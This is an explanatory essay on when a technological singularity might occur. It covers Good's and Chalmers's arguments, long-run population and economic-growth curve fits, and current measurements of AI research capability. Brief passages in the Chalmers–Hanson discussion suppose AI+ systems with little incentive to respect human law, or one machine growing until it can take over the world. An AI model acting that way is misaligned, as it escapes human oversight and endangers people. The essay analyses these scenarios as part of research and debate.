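# When a technological singularity could happen: the evidence for timescales from years to millennia, and the physical limits of computation

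## What the singularity claim says, and which of its parts carry a date

The technological singularity is a hypothetical future change in which technological progress outruns human control or prediction. Most writers on artificial intelligence (AI) who use the term mean a singularity caused by an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in machine intelligence in which each generation of systems designs a more capable successor. Opinions about when this might happen range from "within a few decades" to "never", partly because people attach dates to different claims.

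The idea of a singularity predates the term. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early writing on the subject, quotes Alan Turing suggesting in 1951 that once machine thinking had started, it would not take long to outstrip human powers. Turing gave no date for the start in that remark. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technology accelerating towards "some essential singularity" in human history. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, credits the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge with introducing the term in 1983, and Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil with popularizing it.

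### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its standard form in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It has four steps.

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human being.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
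4. Those machines could design better ones again, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an essay on the mathematics of self-improving AI, points out that he left the repetition in the fourth step implicit. There is also a small gap between the third step, which compares the machine with human designers, and the fourth, which needs a machine that can design something better than itself. Chalmers closes the gap for the first round by arguing that if people designed the machine and it is a better designer than they are, it can improve on their design and so make something better than itself.

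None of the four steps includes a date. The first defines a machine without claiming that one will exist. The second classifies an activity. The third concerns what a machine could design, but not how long the design would take, and the fourth holds whether a round takes a day or a generation. Good separately guessed that someone would, more probably than not, build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. No one did, but that does not refute any of the steps. A person can accept all four and still expect no such machine for five hundred years.

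### Three meanings of one word

*An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine meanings of "technological singularity" found in the literature and sorts the main ones into three groups. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) had already described the same three as schools of thought and separated a modest core claim from a strong one in each.

The meaning associated with Kurzweil is accelerating change. Its core claim is that technology speeds up its own development, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. In the strong form, progress follows smooth, typically exponential curves, which forecasters can use to predict roughly when a given technology will arrive. Vinge's meaning is a limit to prediction. Only someone at least as intelligent as a superhuman intelligence could know what it would do, so we can't predict the future beyond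 its creation. The third meaning is Good's intelligence explosion. In its strong form, it resembles a nuclear chain reaction because each improvement in intelligence triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size.

Only accelerating change comes with a method for producing a date. Vinge (1993) dated his singularity in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, writing that he would be surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030. He based this largely on the steady trend in computer hardware, so the date came from an argument about accelerating change rather than from the limit to prediction.

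Yudkowsky observed that the three core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to conflict. Moore's law, for example, is the regular doubling in the number of transistors on a chip. Someone who extends it past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to describe the year 2099 assumes both that such an AI would leave the future predictable and that it would not speed up progress in chips. The same problem affects any date after the arrival of human-level AI, including the date of Kurzweil's singularity. He expected human-level AI by 2030 and, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Progress at light speed*, put the singularity at around 2045.

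### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Growth is exponential when the doubling time stays constant, and exponential growth never reaches infinity. *Reinventing humanity* presents Kurzweil's view that the rate of innovation doubles every decade, so that the whole twentieth century amounted to about 20 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. The next 20 years' worth of progress would take 14 years, and the 20 after that only seven. Kurzweil wrote in *The Singularity Is Near* that growth rates would "still be finite", though extreme enough to look vertical to unenhanced human beings.

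He also wrote of a "knee of the curve", the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable. That stage depends on the observer, because an exponential curve has the same shape everywhere and redrawing it on a different scale moves the apparent bend. To get a date from the curve, a forecaster has to add a threshold from elsewhere, such as an estimate of how much computing a human-level machine needs.

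In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time itself shrinks, so fast that the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. Yudkowsky gave the standard illustration in 1996, and Chalmers quotes it. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of researchers' work, and that AI systems of human ability take over the research. Their first doubling takes two years. They then run twice as fast, so the next two years' worth of work takes one calendar year, the next takes six months, and the one after that takes three months. However many doublings follow, the total time in years, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, never exceeds 4.

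| Years after AI takes over the research | Speed if it doubles every two years | Speed if each doubling takes half as long as the last |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 3.7 | 16 |
| 4 | 4 | no finite value |

The values in the last column lie on the smooth curve 4/(4 − t), where t is the time in years. On this curve, the rate of improvement is proportional to the square of the current speed. More generally, the rate of improvement can be proportional to capability raised to some power p, called the feedback exponent. Growth is hyperbolic when p is above 1, exponential when p is 1, and slower than exponential when p is below 1.

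The formula doesn't forecast when a singularity will happen, for two reasons. Its four years run from the moment when AI takes over the research, and the formula doesn't include that moment. Also, nothing physical would reach infinity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* expresses doubt that anyone in the field expects this, and treats the date in the formula as a time before which some unmodelled factor must take over. Yudkowsky later marked the 1996 article obsolete.

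One such factor is the generation time, which is how long one trip around the feedback loop takes. If a doubling in Yudkowsky's example could never take less than six weeks, the speed would be 64 times its starting level after four years and about 16,000 times after five. Once doublings reached that minimum time, growth would be only exponential. It would still be enormous, so the absence of a literal infinity is a poor reason to dismiss the idea. Sandberg complained that many people had dismissed it for that reason, misled by the mathematical sense of "singularity".

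### Chalmers's version and its time limits

Chalmers rewrote Good's argument so that a critic would have to name the premise he or she rejects. In his terms AI is artificial intelligence at least equal to an average human being's. AI+ exceeds the most intelligent human being, and AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. He put forward three premises, each of them qualified by the words "absent defeaters":

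1. AI will arrive "before long".
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow "soon after".
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will likewise follow "soon after".

It follows that, absent defeaters, there will be AI++ "before too long". Unlike Good's premises, these include time phrases. Chalmers stipulated that "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. He chose these figures to be conservative, and personally put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half.

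The arguments for each premise do not always support its time limit. For the first premise, Chalmers relied on evolution, which produced human intelligence without foresight, and on brain emulation, the close simulation of a brain's internal processes. Responding to critics in *The Singularity: A Reply*, he relied mainly on emulation and sketched a timetable. It allows until the end of this century to simulate individual cells and their connections well, another century for any remaining structure in neurons and the brain's overall architecture, and a third century for the body and its environment. He called these seat-of-the-pants estimates, which seems fair.

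The second premise requires AI to come from an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Machine learning plausibly qualifies. Brain emulation does not obviously qualify, because beyond a certain point a more faithful copy of a brain is no cleverer. Chalmers relied most heavily on emulation to support premise 1, but it is the route that fits premise 2 least well. He answered that emulated brains, run on fast hardware or in large clusters, would help to find an extendible method. That may well be right, but it makes the premise depend more on the phrase "soon after".

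Chalmers based the third premise on a proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the thesis holds, the steps add up to superintelligence, but they may not if it fails. In his example of failure, a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then to 2.5%, and so on. Such a series levels off about 21% above its starting point. Even if the thesis holds, it doesn't give a timescale. Chalmers noted that his derivation of premise 3 leaves out "soon after", and that restoring it requires the further assumption that AI+ systems will run on hardware much faster than the human brain.

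The remaining qualification, "absent defeaters", applies to all the dates. A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Chalmers divided defeaters into situational ones, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy or money, and motivational ones, which he thought the most likely. For example, people might lose interest in building AI+, governments might block it by legal, financial or military means, or AI+ systems might decline to build successors.

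Chalmers deliberately defined "defeater" narrowly, because if the term covered anything that stopped a singularity, his conclusion would be nearly trivial. A hundred-year ban on the research counts as a defeater because it would delay superintelligence without making any premise false. An upper limit on intelligence just above the human level would make a premise false, so it doesn't count. Three centuries without superintelligence would therefore be evidence against Chalmers's argument only if none of the defeaters on his list had occurred.

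### Onset, speed, ceiling and window

Chalmers's two phrases distinguish two quantities that the word "soon" conflates. Onset is the date when the self-improvement that drives an intelligence explosion begins. Speed after onset is how quickly capability then rises. Debates about timing also involve the ceiling, which is the highest level of computation or capability that physics or engineering allows, and the window, which is the span of future time in which an onset remains possible.

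An intelligence explosion could start late and still be fast. Suppose human-level AI arrives in the 2290s, as in Chalmers's slowest timetable, and Yudkowsky's series of doublings then begins. Computing speed would rise 32-fold in under four years, which would be as abrupt a change as any predicted for the 2030s.

An intelligence explosion that starts early can also be slow. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes feedback loops by what they include. A loop that includes only software has the shortest delays, because it waits only for new models to be trained, while a loop that includes chip production has to wait for new factories. Suppose the loop started today, but software improvements alone were too weak to sustain it. If each round took five years and raised capability by a fifth (figures chosen only for illustration), a tenfold rise would take 13 rounds,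 or 65 years.

Onset is harder to identify than its definition suggests. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists cases in which AI has already contributed to AI research, from better training algorithms in 2016 to code for new AI systems in 2026. By a generous standard, the feedback loop has therefore been running for a decade. But these contributions mark an onset only if they lead to an explosion, so observers can identify an onset only in hindsight.

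Progress can also look sudden when its speed has not changed. Sandberg formalised a sketch by Yudkowsky in which machine intelligence grows at a constant rate from far below the human level. Observers are poor at telling low levels of intelligence apart, so they notice almost no progress until machines pass through the narrow human range and beyond.

The ceiling and the window constrain these two quantities but do not determine either. A high ceiling leaves room for many doublings but does not cause them to begin. A late onset is possible if the window is long, but the window's length does not change the probability of an early one.

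### Soon compared with what?

The economist Robin Hanson objected that Chalmers's conclusion was too weak. Human capacities have grown enormously over history, and at an increasing rate. If that continued, he argued, civilisation would reach something fitting Chalmers's description of superintelligence within a few centuries, and no special argument about machines was needed to show this. Hanson thought the conflicts Chalmers feared between people and machines resembled ordinary conflicts between older and younger generations, which societies manage with savings, contracts and bequests.

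Chalmers replied that this ignored time. IQ scores have risen by about three points a decade. At that rate they would rise 90 points in 300 years, which might be enough to reach AI+ but is far less than the distance from a mouse to a human. He also thought the comparison with generations failed when it came to power, because humans might have too little to offer AI+ systems in exchange for loyalty, and the systems might have little incentive to respect human law.

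Hanson replied in *When Is "Soon"?* that such a gap in power makes sense if one machine in a basement grows over a weekend until it can take over the world, but much less sense if civilisation as a whole speeds up. He imagined the next 300 years containing as much change as the last 100,000. People many generations apart have always differed vastly in power, he argued, but conflicts stayed manageable because overlapping generations were roughly equal. If that held in the faster future, the same arrangements could work, with events closer together. Great change "within centuries" therefore does not by itself raise the problems of a sudden local explosion. A writer who worries about those problems should either admit to assuming such an explosion or explain how the problems would arise without one.

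Hanson concluded from the dispute that, in general, "soon" means little without a second timescale for comparison. A patient told that a cancer will kill "soon" needs to know whether that means before a cure arrives or before the children are grown. If the disease progressed ten times faster than expected but medical research moved a hundred times faster, the patient might have no reason to complain.

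The rule is sound, and it also weakens Hanson's argument a little. Chalmers allowed centuries for AI to arrive but only decades for each of the next two steps, so a person could be born before AI+ and grow old among systems as far beyond humans in intelligence as humans are beyond mice. Hanson considered a similar case, in which a few members of each generation are preserved and then revived at various points over the next thousand generations, and he doubted that their presence would make the conflicts unmanageable. Yet in his earlier commentary he had listed faster growth among the things that might change the problem, since more generations would then be alive at once and would differ more in ability. His argument depends on an unbroken series of generations between the oldest and the newest, each nearly equal to the next and with reasons to keep its bargains with the one before. Whether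 that series has gaps matters more than how long it takes to form, and this depends on the speed of progress after onset and how widely the gains spread, not on the century in which it starts.

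## Extrapolating long historical trends

A forecaster who thinks of the singularity as accelerating change can fit a curve to a long record of human population or economic output, then read off the year in which the curve reaches infinity or switches to a faster pace. This calculation uses no facts about machines. The method is attractive because a record thousands of years long includes the effects of plagues, wars and inventions that nobody foresaw, so it may capture something that a forecast based on present conditions misses. The resulting dates range from several that have already passed to 3130.

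### Infinite population in November 2026

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. Students of animal populations usually assume that growth slows as numbers rise, because crowded animals compete for food. The three authors, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, thought the opposite might hold for people. Because people communicate, a larger population can cooperate better against its environment, and may therefore grow faster. Slightly simplified, their formula is

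N = C/(t_s − t)

where N is the population, t is the year, t_s is the year in which the population becomes infinite, and C is a constant. This is the same kind of curve as in Yudkowsky's example of doubling computer speeds, with a feedback exponent of 2. The best fit put C at 179 billion person-years and t_s at 2026.87, or about the middle of November 2026. The authors settled on Friday the 13th, which was von Foerster's birthday.

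Taking the reciprocal of the formula gives 1/N = (t_s − t)/C. This falls by 1/C every year, so a graph of 1/N against time is a straight line, and N becomes infinite where the line reaches zero. The population also doubles whenever the remaining time halves. The formula gives 1.5 billion people 120 years before t_s, 3 billion at 60 years before, and 6 billion at 30 years before. The formula's typical error across two thousand years of data was about 7%.

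The formula later failed. It gives about 26 billion people for the start of 2020, more than three times the actual number of just under 8 billion. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half, according to *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020).

Von Foerster and colleagues gave the date an uncertainty of 5.5 years either way. That range covered only how precisely the data fixed t_s if population kept following the formula, not the chance that it would stop doing so. They thought this unlikely for the time being because the formula had worked so well in the past. They calculated that Charlemagne could have used it to predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They expected the pattern to hold for at least three more generations, but it held for less than two.

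In early October 2026, the doomsday date of 13 November was five weeks away. Researchers plan to mark it with a meeting in Vienna on 12 and 13 November. The topics listed in Complexity Science Hub's *13 November 2026 Doomsday Conference* include "the necessity of shifting the doomsday from time to time".

### Two fits, eleven centuries apart

The physicist organising that meeting has already moved the date. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, used estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and a more flexible equation:

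dN/dt = N/T + N²/C

The left-hand side is the number of people added per year. While the population is small, the first term on the right dominates and the population grows exponentially, multiplying by about 2.7 every T years. Once it is large, the second term dominates and growth becomes hyperbolic.

The equation reaches infinity in the year 3130, with T at 2,800 years, when it is fitted to the data up to 1700. The paper's abstract gives T as 2,080 years, but it probably swaps two digits, because the text uses 2,800 throughout and the paper's other constants agree only with that figure. When the equation is fitted to the data from 1700 to 2000, it reaches infinity in 2030. The predicted date is therefore either a few years or eleven centuries away, depending on the period fitted.

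The two curves cross in 1693, when there were a little under 600 million people. At about that time, population growth became roughly four times as fast. On a hyperbolic curve, this cuts the time left before the curve reaches infinity to about a quarter, here from some 1,440 years to some 340. If growth had stayed on the earlier curve, there would be about 0.8 billion people today. Someone in 1700 with perfect records and Yakovenko's equation would have had no reason to expect growth to leave that curve. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that Elizabeth I could have predicted the right date to within 110 years.

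Yakovenko attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and the mass burning of fossil fuels. As evidence, he shows that atmospheric carbon dioxide and population rose in proportion to each other from 1700 to 2000. This is consistent with fuel driving population growth, but also with a larger population burning more fuel, and Yakovenko's equations include both effects. Whether the change occurred is disputed. *Mathematical Analysis of Anthropogenic Signatures* (2018) fits one hyperbola to world population and finds that the Industrial Revolution had no effect on population's path. The paper's constants imply infinite population in the mid-2040s and infinite world economic output in 1979.

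Even when researchers agree on the era, the data do not fix the date firmly. Yakovenko describes how Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette set the year when the formula reaches infinity at 2030, 2040 and 2050 in turn, and could fit the data up to 2000 each time by slightly changing the formula's power. Yakovenko prefers 2030, partly because only that year also lets his formula for the slowdown match what happened after 2000.

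After 2000, the graph of 1/N stopped following the straight line and began to level off above zero. To describe this, Yakovenko replaced t_s − t in the simple formula with √((t_s − t)² + τ²), where τ is 32 years. The square root never reaches zero, so the population peaks instead of becoming infinite. He predicts a maximum of 8.23 billion in 2030, 2% above the 2023 figure of 8.06 billion. The United Nations expects a peak in the mid-2080s, so the years just after 2030 should provide a fairly clear test of his formula.

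His predictions for after the peak deserve less confidence. His population curve is symmetrical because of the formula he chose, not because of data on births and deaths. It falls to 5.82 billion by 2062, which would require deaths to exceed births by an average of 75 million a year.

### Growth in steps

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, modelled world output over two million years and doubted that growth followed a single accelerating curve. His best-fitting hyperbola reached infinity in 2004 and missed the data by 10% on average. A series of exponentials, each with a fixed doubling time, missed by less than 2%, although it had more constants to adjust. On this account, the economy grows at a steady rate for a very long time while a faster mode of growth develops inside it, too small to notice until it is large enough to determine the overall growth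 rate.

Hanson combined the growth modes with a formula that lets each transition be sudden or gradual. For two modes producing x and y, total output is (x^a + y^a)^(1/a), and a higher value of a makes the transition sharper. In his May 2000 revision, the best fit had three modes.

| Mode | Doubling time | When it became, or would become, dominant | Doublings of world output attributed to it |
|---|---|---|---|
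| Foraging | 224,000 years | about 2 million BCE | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | more than 9.2 so far |

To forecast the next transition, Hanson assumed that a new mode would speed up growth by about as much as earlier modes had. He counted the growth of animal brains, whose maximum size doubled every 34 million years, as a mode before foraging. Farming grew about 250 times faster than foraging, and industry about 140 times faster than farming. A similar speed-up would make the economy double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. If such a mode first became noticeable in 2041, output would grow by a larger factor in the next six years than it had since two million BCE. Hanson mentioned computers replacing most human labour as one way this might begin.

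The timing is much less certain than the speed. If the industrial era lasts for as many doublings of output as foraging or farming did, it should have ended by 1976 or 1996. If it lasts for as many as brain growth did, it ends in 2072. Counting the doublings differently gives 2067, 2075 or 2120, and a model that adds the exponentials together gives dates from 1963 to 2162. Each set of dates rests on three or four earlier transitions, one of which concerns animals rather than economies.

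Hanson also checked what his models would have predicted from data ending in 1900. The simple sum of exponentials predicted 35-fold growth over the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold. His preferred three-mode model predicted only 22-fold growth. It gave almost the same doubling time for industry as it did with the full data, but had industry becoming dominant in 2060 instead of 2020. He concluded that such models estimate growth rates more reliably than dates.

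Growth after 2000 was also slower than the constants in the table imply. Output should have doubled in about 13 years, but in the series that Roodman used, it took 19.

Hanson's forecasts also depended on which model he used. Hanson (1998), *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a June message to an online discussion list, put the next growth mode within about fifty years. Hanson (1998), *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, an essay from the same month, modeled the supply and demand for investment capital and arrived at roughly a century and a half. By December 2000, Hanson was writing that the historical pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century. That caution seems about right, since the pattern rests on so few transitions.

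### Roodman's model of world output

David Roodman, then at the funding organisation Open Philanthropy, returned to a single accelerating curve but allowed for chance. Earlier curve-fitters had mostly treated history as a smooth path with some error around it. In Roodman (2020), *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, a shock such as a plague changes the path itself, and its effects carry forward. In outline, the model is

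growth rate = s·y^B + δ + a random shock

where y is gross world product, s is a constant, and δ is a steady upward or downward drift. B measures how strongly growth responds to the size of the economy. With B at zero growth is exponential, and with B above zero it tends to become hyperbolic. Using estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2019, Roodman put B at 0.55, which corresponds to a feedback exponent of 1.55. An economy twice as large would grow about 46% faster.

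Roodman ran the fitted model forward many times from 10,000 BCE, and the outcomes varied widely by chance. Among 20 sample runs, output reached infinity before 3000 BCE in one and had not reached it by 5000 CE in others. The median date was 1527. When he started from actual output in 2019, the median was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side. The probability that output would never reach infinity was about 1 in 10^69.

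The effects would appear earlier than that. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* uses the model to calculate a 50% chance that the world economy will be growing by at least 30% a year by 2043.

These probabilities are far less certain than they look. As Roodman notes, they allow for random events and for imprecise estimates of the constants, but not for the possibility that the equation is wrong. He tested the equation by fitting it to the data before a given date and then predicting the next figure. If the model were right, actual outcomes would fall evenly across the predicted range. But output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile, and all four figures since 1990 were low. He took this as strong evidence that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past, and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than earlier history would suggest.

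A simpler record shows the same slowdown. *Hyperbolic growth*, a post, lists how long each doubling of world output took. The time fell from 1,000 years for the first doubling after the year 0 to 15 years for the one that ended in 1975. The next doubling took 20 years, and the one after that was taking longer still.

The slowdown delays the projected date by about two decades. Without the random shocks and the drift, the time left on Roodman's curve is 1/(B × growth rate). To reach infinity in 2047, the economy would have needed to be growing at about 6.5% a year in 2019, but its average since 2000 was about 3.7%. At that rate, the formula gives 50 years, or around 2070. Even this later date is right only if growth starts accelerating again immediately.

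Estimates of early output also depend heavily on estimates of population. Most people lived close to subsistence until about 1800, so economists estimate early output largely by multiplying a guess at population by a very low income. Roodman's figure for 10,000 BCE is 4 million people at $400 a year each. The output and population curves share much of their early evidence, so their agreement is weaker support than it appears. A participant in the online debate *Does economic history point toward a singularity* wrote that "the data are so bad" that advanced mathematics may add little to ordinary argument.

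Roodman does not expect output to become infinite, since the time inventions take to spread is enough to prevent it. When he added exhaustible natural resources to a related model, output shot up and then collapsed. He thinks the human economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth make it look, and that it might explode, collapse or do some of each. He considers AI the most plausible cause of an explosion.

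Roodman also reasonably questions the assumption that steady growth will continue. Income per person in the United States has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820, but standard economic models produce such steady growth only because economists build it into them. Roodman therefore cannot rule out that the steady growth is a pause in acceleration lasting a century or two. Growth might accelerate again, but this argument gives no reason to favour 2047.

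### Could AI put growth back on the old curve?

In *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2019) proposed a reason why the acceleration stopped. For most of history, more output supported more people, more people had more ideas, and more ideas raised output. Higher output stopped leading to more people when people in richer societies began to have fewer children. If AI can do research, a richer world could add researchers by buying more computers, and growth could accelerate again.

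The explanation has support from growth economics. Davidson (2021) argues in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that models in which research drives growth, combined with the fall in birth rates, can account for both ten thousand years of acceleration and the steady growth of the last 150 years in the most advanced economies.

The year 1960 fits less well because, although world population growth peaked later that decade, growth per person in the leading economies had by Davidson's account already been steady for most of a century. In the United States, according to Roodman, population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income per person grew at a roughly constant rate.

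*Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* suggests how to reconcile these facts. In the models it considers most plausible, new ideas become harder to find, so the population must grow just to keep economic growth steady. For growth to accelerate, rising output must also make the population grow faster. On that view, it is unsurprising that growth has not sped up since 1880. Alexander's argument still stands, but the link between output and population growth seems to have weakened gradually, and in the richest countries first.

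AI would restore the link only if extra spending on computers produced extra research even when the number of people stayed the same. A system that makes each scientist twice as productive would boost growth, but the number of scientists would still depend on births and education. How completely AI must replace human researchers is a question for growth theory. The historical curves have no bearing on it, since every researcher in the record was human.

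If the link were restored, growth would start accelerating from its current rate, not from the rate it would have reached by now on the old curve. With Roodman's value for B and growth of 3.7% a year, the formula reaches infinity 50 years after the link is restored. If growth stays at 3.7% until the link is restored, the date is 2080 for a restoration in 2030 and 2250 for one in 2200.

The 50 years are doubtful because B describes an economy in which raising a new worker takes about two decades. Yakovenko suggests that population stopped growing hyperbolically because its growth time had fallen to the length of a human life and could not fall much further. Software takes far less time to copy than a person takes to grow up, so an economy staffed by AI could accelerate much more sharply than the historical curve. It could also accelerate less if chips, electricity or physical experiments replaced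 people as the scarce input. In both cases, the starting date depends on when AI systems can do research without human help, which cannot be inferred from population or output records.

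## What measurements of today's AI systems show about timing

Tests of AI systems may show when they will do research without human help, which records of population and output cannot. Much AI research consists of writing programs and running experiments, so several organisations now measure how much of that work AI can do and how quickly the amount is growing. Some of these measures are rising so fast that two more years at the same pace would produce systems able to finish a month's work alone. But the spending and computing power behind these trends can't keep multiplying for long.

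### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures their abilities in terms of human working time. It collects tasks in programming, cybersecurity and machine learning, and records how long skilled people take to do them. It then gives the same tasks to an AI system and fits a curve that shows how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the system's 50% time horizon. A system with a one-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour, though the system itself may need only minutes.

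| System | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The first four values come from METR (2026), *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January. A correction in March lowered the values for recent systems by up to 20%, equivalent to about a month of progress at the current pace.

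In the January table, the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. Figures in Shivam's *AI singularity explained* roughly match the recent rate. They put the horizon at about four minutes in March 2024 and roughly 12 hours in early 2026, which is seven and a half doublings in 23 months, or one every 93 days. Later estimates are slower. The UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, both put the doubling time at about four months, as does 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article the careers-advice organisation updated in October 2026. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means a system that does almost all cognitive tasks better than people.) A horizon that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year, compared with 17-fold if it doubles every 89 days.

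METR can't currently settle which is right, because the best systems succeed at nearly all of its tasks. They fail too rarely for METR to estimate the task length at which they succeed 50% of the time, so it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

A month of full-time work is about 167 hours. If the 50% horizon was 16 hours in March 2026 and doubles every four months, it reaches a month in about May 2027. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, thought 100 hours was plausible by the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*. But at an 80% success rate, 80,000 Hours puts the horizon at only three hours in September 2026, which would reach a month in about August 2028 with the same doubling time. The choice of success rate alone moves the date by 15 months. A 50% success rate may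 be good enough for research in which a computer can easily check each result and discard the failures, but not for work in which an undetected mistake spoils everything that follows.

### A combined score

The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch found that growth sped up by about 90% after April 2024. Since then, the best score has risen by a fairly steady 14 or 15 points a year.

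This index grows linearly and METR's time horizon grows exponentially, although both describe much the same systems, so the apparent shape of progress depends partly on the scale. Neither series can show by itself that growth is hyperbolic. A sudden change in pace, such as the one in 2024, is easier to interpret. 80,000 Hours attributes the faster growth in time horizons to reinforcement learning, a training method in which developers set problems with checkable answers and adjust the system towards the reasoning that solved them. Because people developed that method, the acceleration is evidence that a good idea can speed up progress, but not that AI systems had begun to speed it up themselves.

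### How much AI research AI already does

The most direct evidence about onset comes from the laboratories, which have an interest in how that evidence looks. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. The six-month rise is striking, but it is a poor basis for extrapolation because a share can't exceed 100% and companies presumably hand over the easiest work first.

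Anthropic also asks its models to make a small training program run as fast as possible. The average speed-up rose from 2.9 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026, according to The Decoder, while a human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach four times. In a separate experiment described by Shivam, Claude agents worked on an open-ended problem in AI safety research and closed 97% of the gap between the starting performance and the best available. Two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules for the agents. Anthropic said that its models still fall well short in choosing their own goals, and that self-improvement "is not inevitable".

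A newer test measures part of that missing judgement. NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) describes TasteVal, in which P-Zero Research gave AI systems eight tasks drawn from real AI development and compared them with 24 human experts. The best system, Claude Opus 5.5, beat the human baseline at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost per attempt. P-Zero found that the systems' "experimental research taste" had doubled about every three months since December 2025. This trend covers only about three doublings, on a scale the test's designers chose. The test covers designing experiments and interpreting their results, but not choosing which problems to work on.

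### The case for a near onset

80,000 Hours combines these trends into a forecast. The computing power used to train AI systems has grown more than fourfold a year, and better algorithms have made each unit of it about three times as effective each year. Together, these have increased effective computing power twelvefold a year. Reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better software for carrying out tasks then added three more sources of improvement. Whenever one source seemed nearly exhausted, researchers found another within a year or two.

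Forecasts based on these trends have recently been too cautious. In August 2025, the 80,000 Hours article predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. AI systems had effectively exhausted the test by September 2026.

Income from the most advanced AI systems is harder to game as evidence, since customers pay only for what they find useful. It has reached about $100 billion a year and has more than tripled annually for four years. Growth has also sped up, from threefold in 2024 to 4.7-fold in 2025 and 5.5-fold so far in 2026. If income tripled each year, it would reach $10 trillion around 2030. One guess is that a system earning that much could do most work that people can do remotely.

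The final step is a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up AI research. They are strongest in programming and mathematics, which are also large parts of that research. Once a system can complete month-long research tasks, a company could run millions of copies, each reading papers, proposing algorithms and testing them in small experiments. 80,000 Hours thinks this could compress three to five years of progress into less than one. Whether the loop would sustain itself is a question for growth models, but given the measurements, it is reasonable to ask it about this decade.

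### Where the evidence is weaker

Speeding up one part of a job has a limited effect on the whole. If programming takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it four times as fast, the researcher's total output rises by 60%. Even if AI made programming instant, output would only double, because the other half of the work would take as long as before. This may explain how large gains in programming speed could raise the pace of research only modestly.

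Estimates of the programming gain also disagree. Anthropic's surveys of its employees gave a figure of 1.25 times and, seven months later, four times. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the gain at AI companies is now about two times. It calculates that if the trend continued, the gain would reach 20 times in 2028, enough to noticeably speed up overall progress. Overall progress would speed up that much only if AI also took over some of the other work, or if programming were a larger share of the bottleneck than in the example above.

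In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as showing little or no improvement. If he is right, AI systems can improve rapidly on self-contained problems without becoming much more useful in the research that would drive an intelligence explosion. Results from one company's set of tasks are weak evidence for such a general conclusion, although the tasks do test the relevant kind of work.

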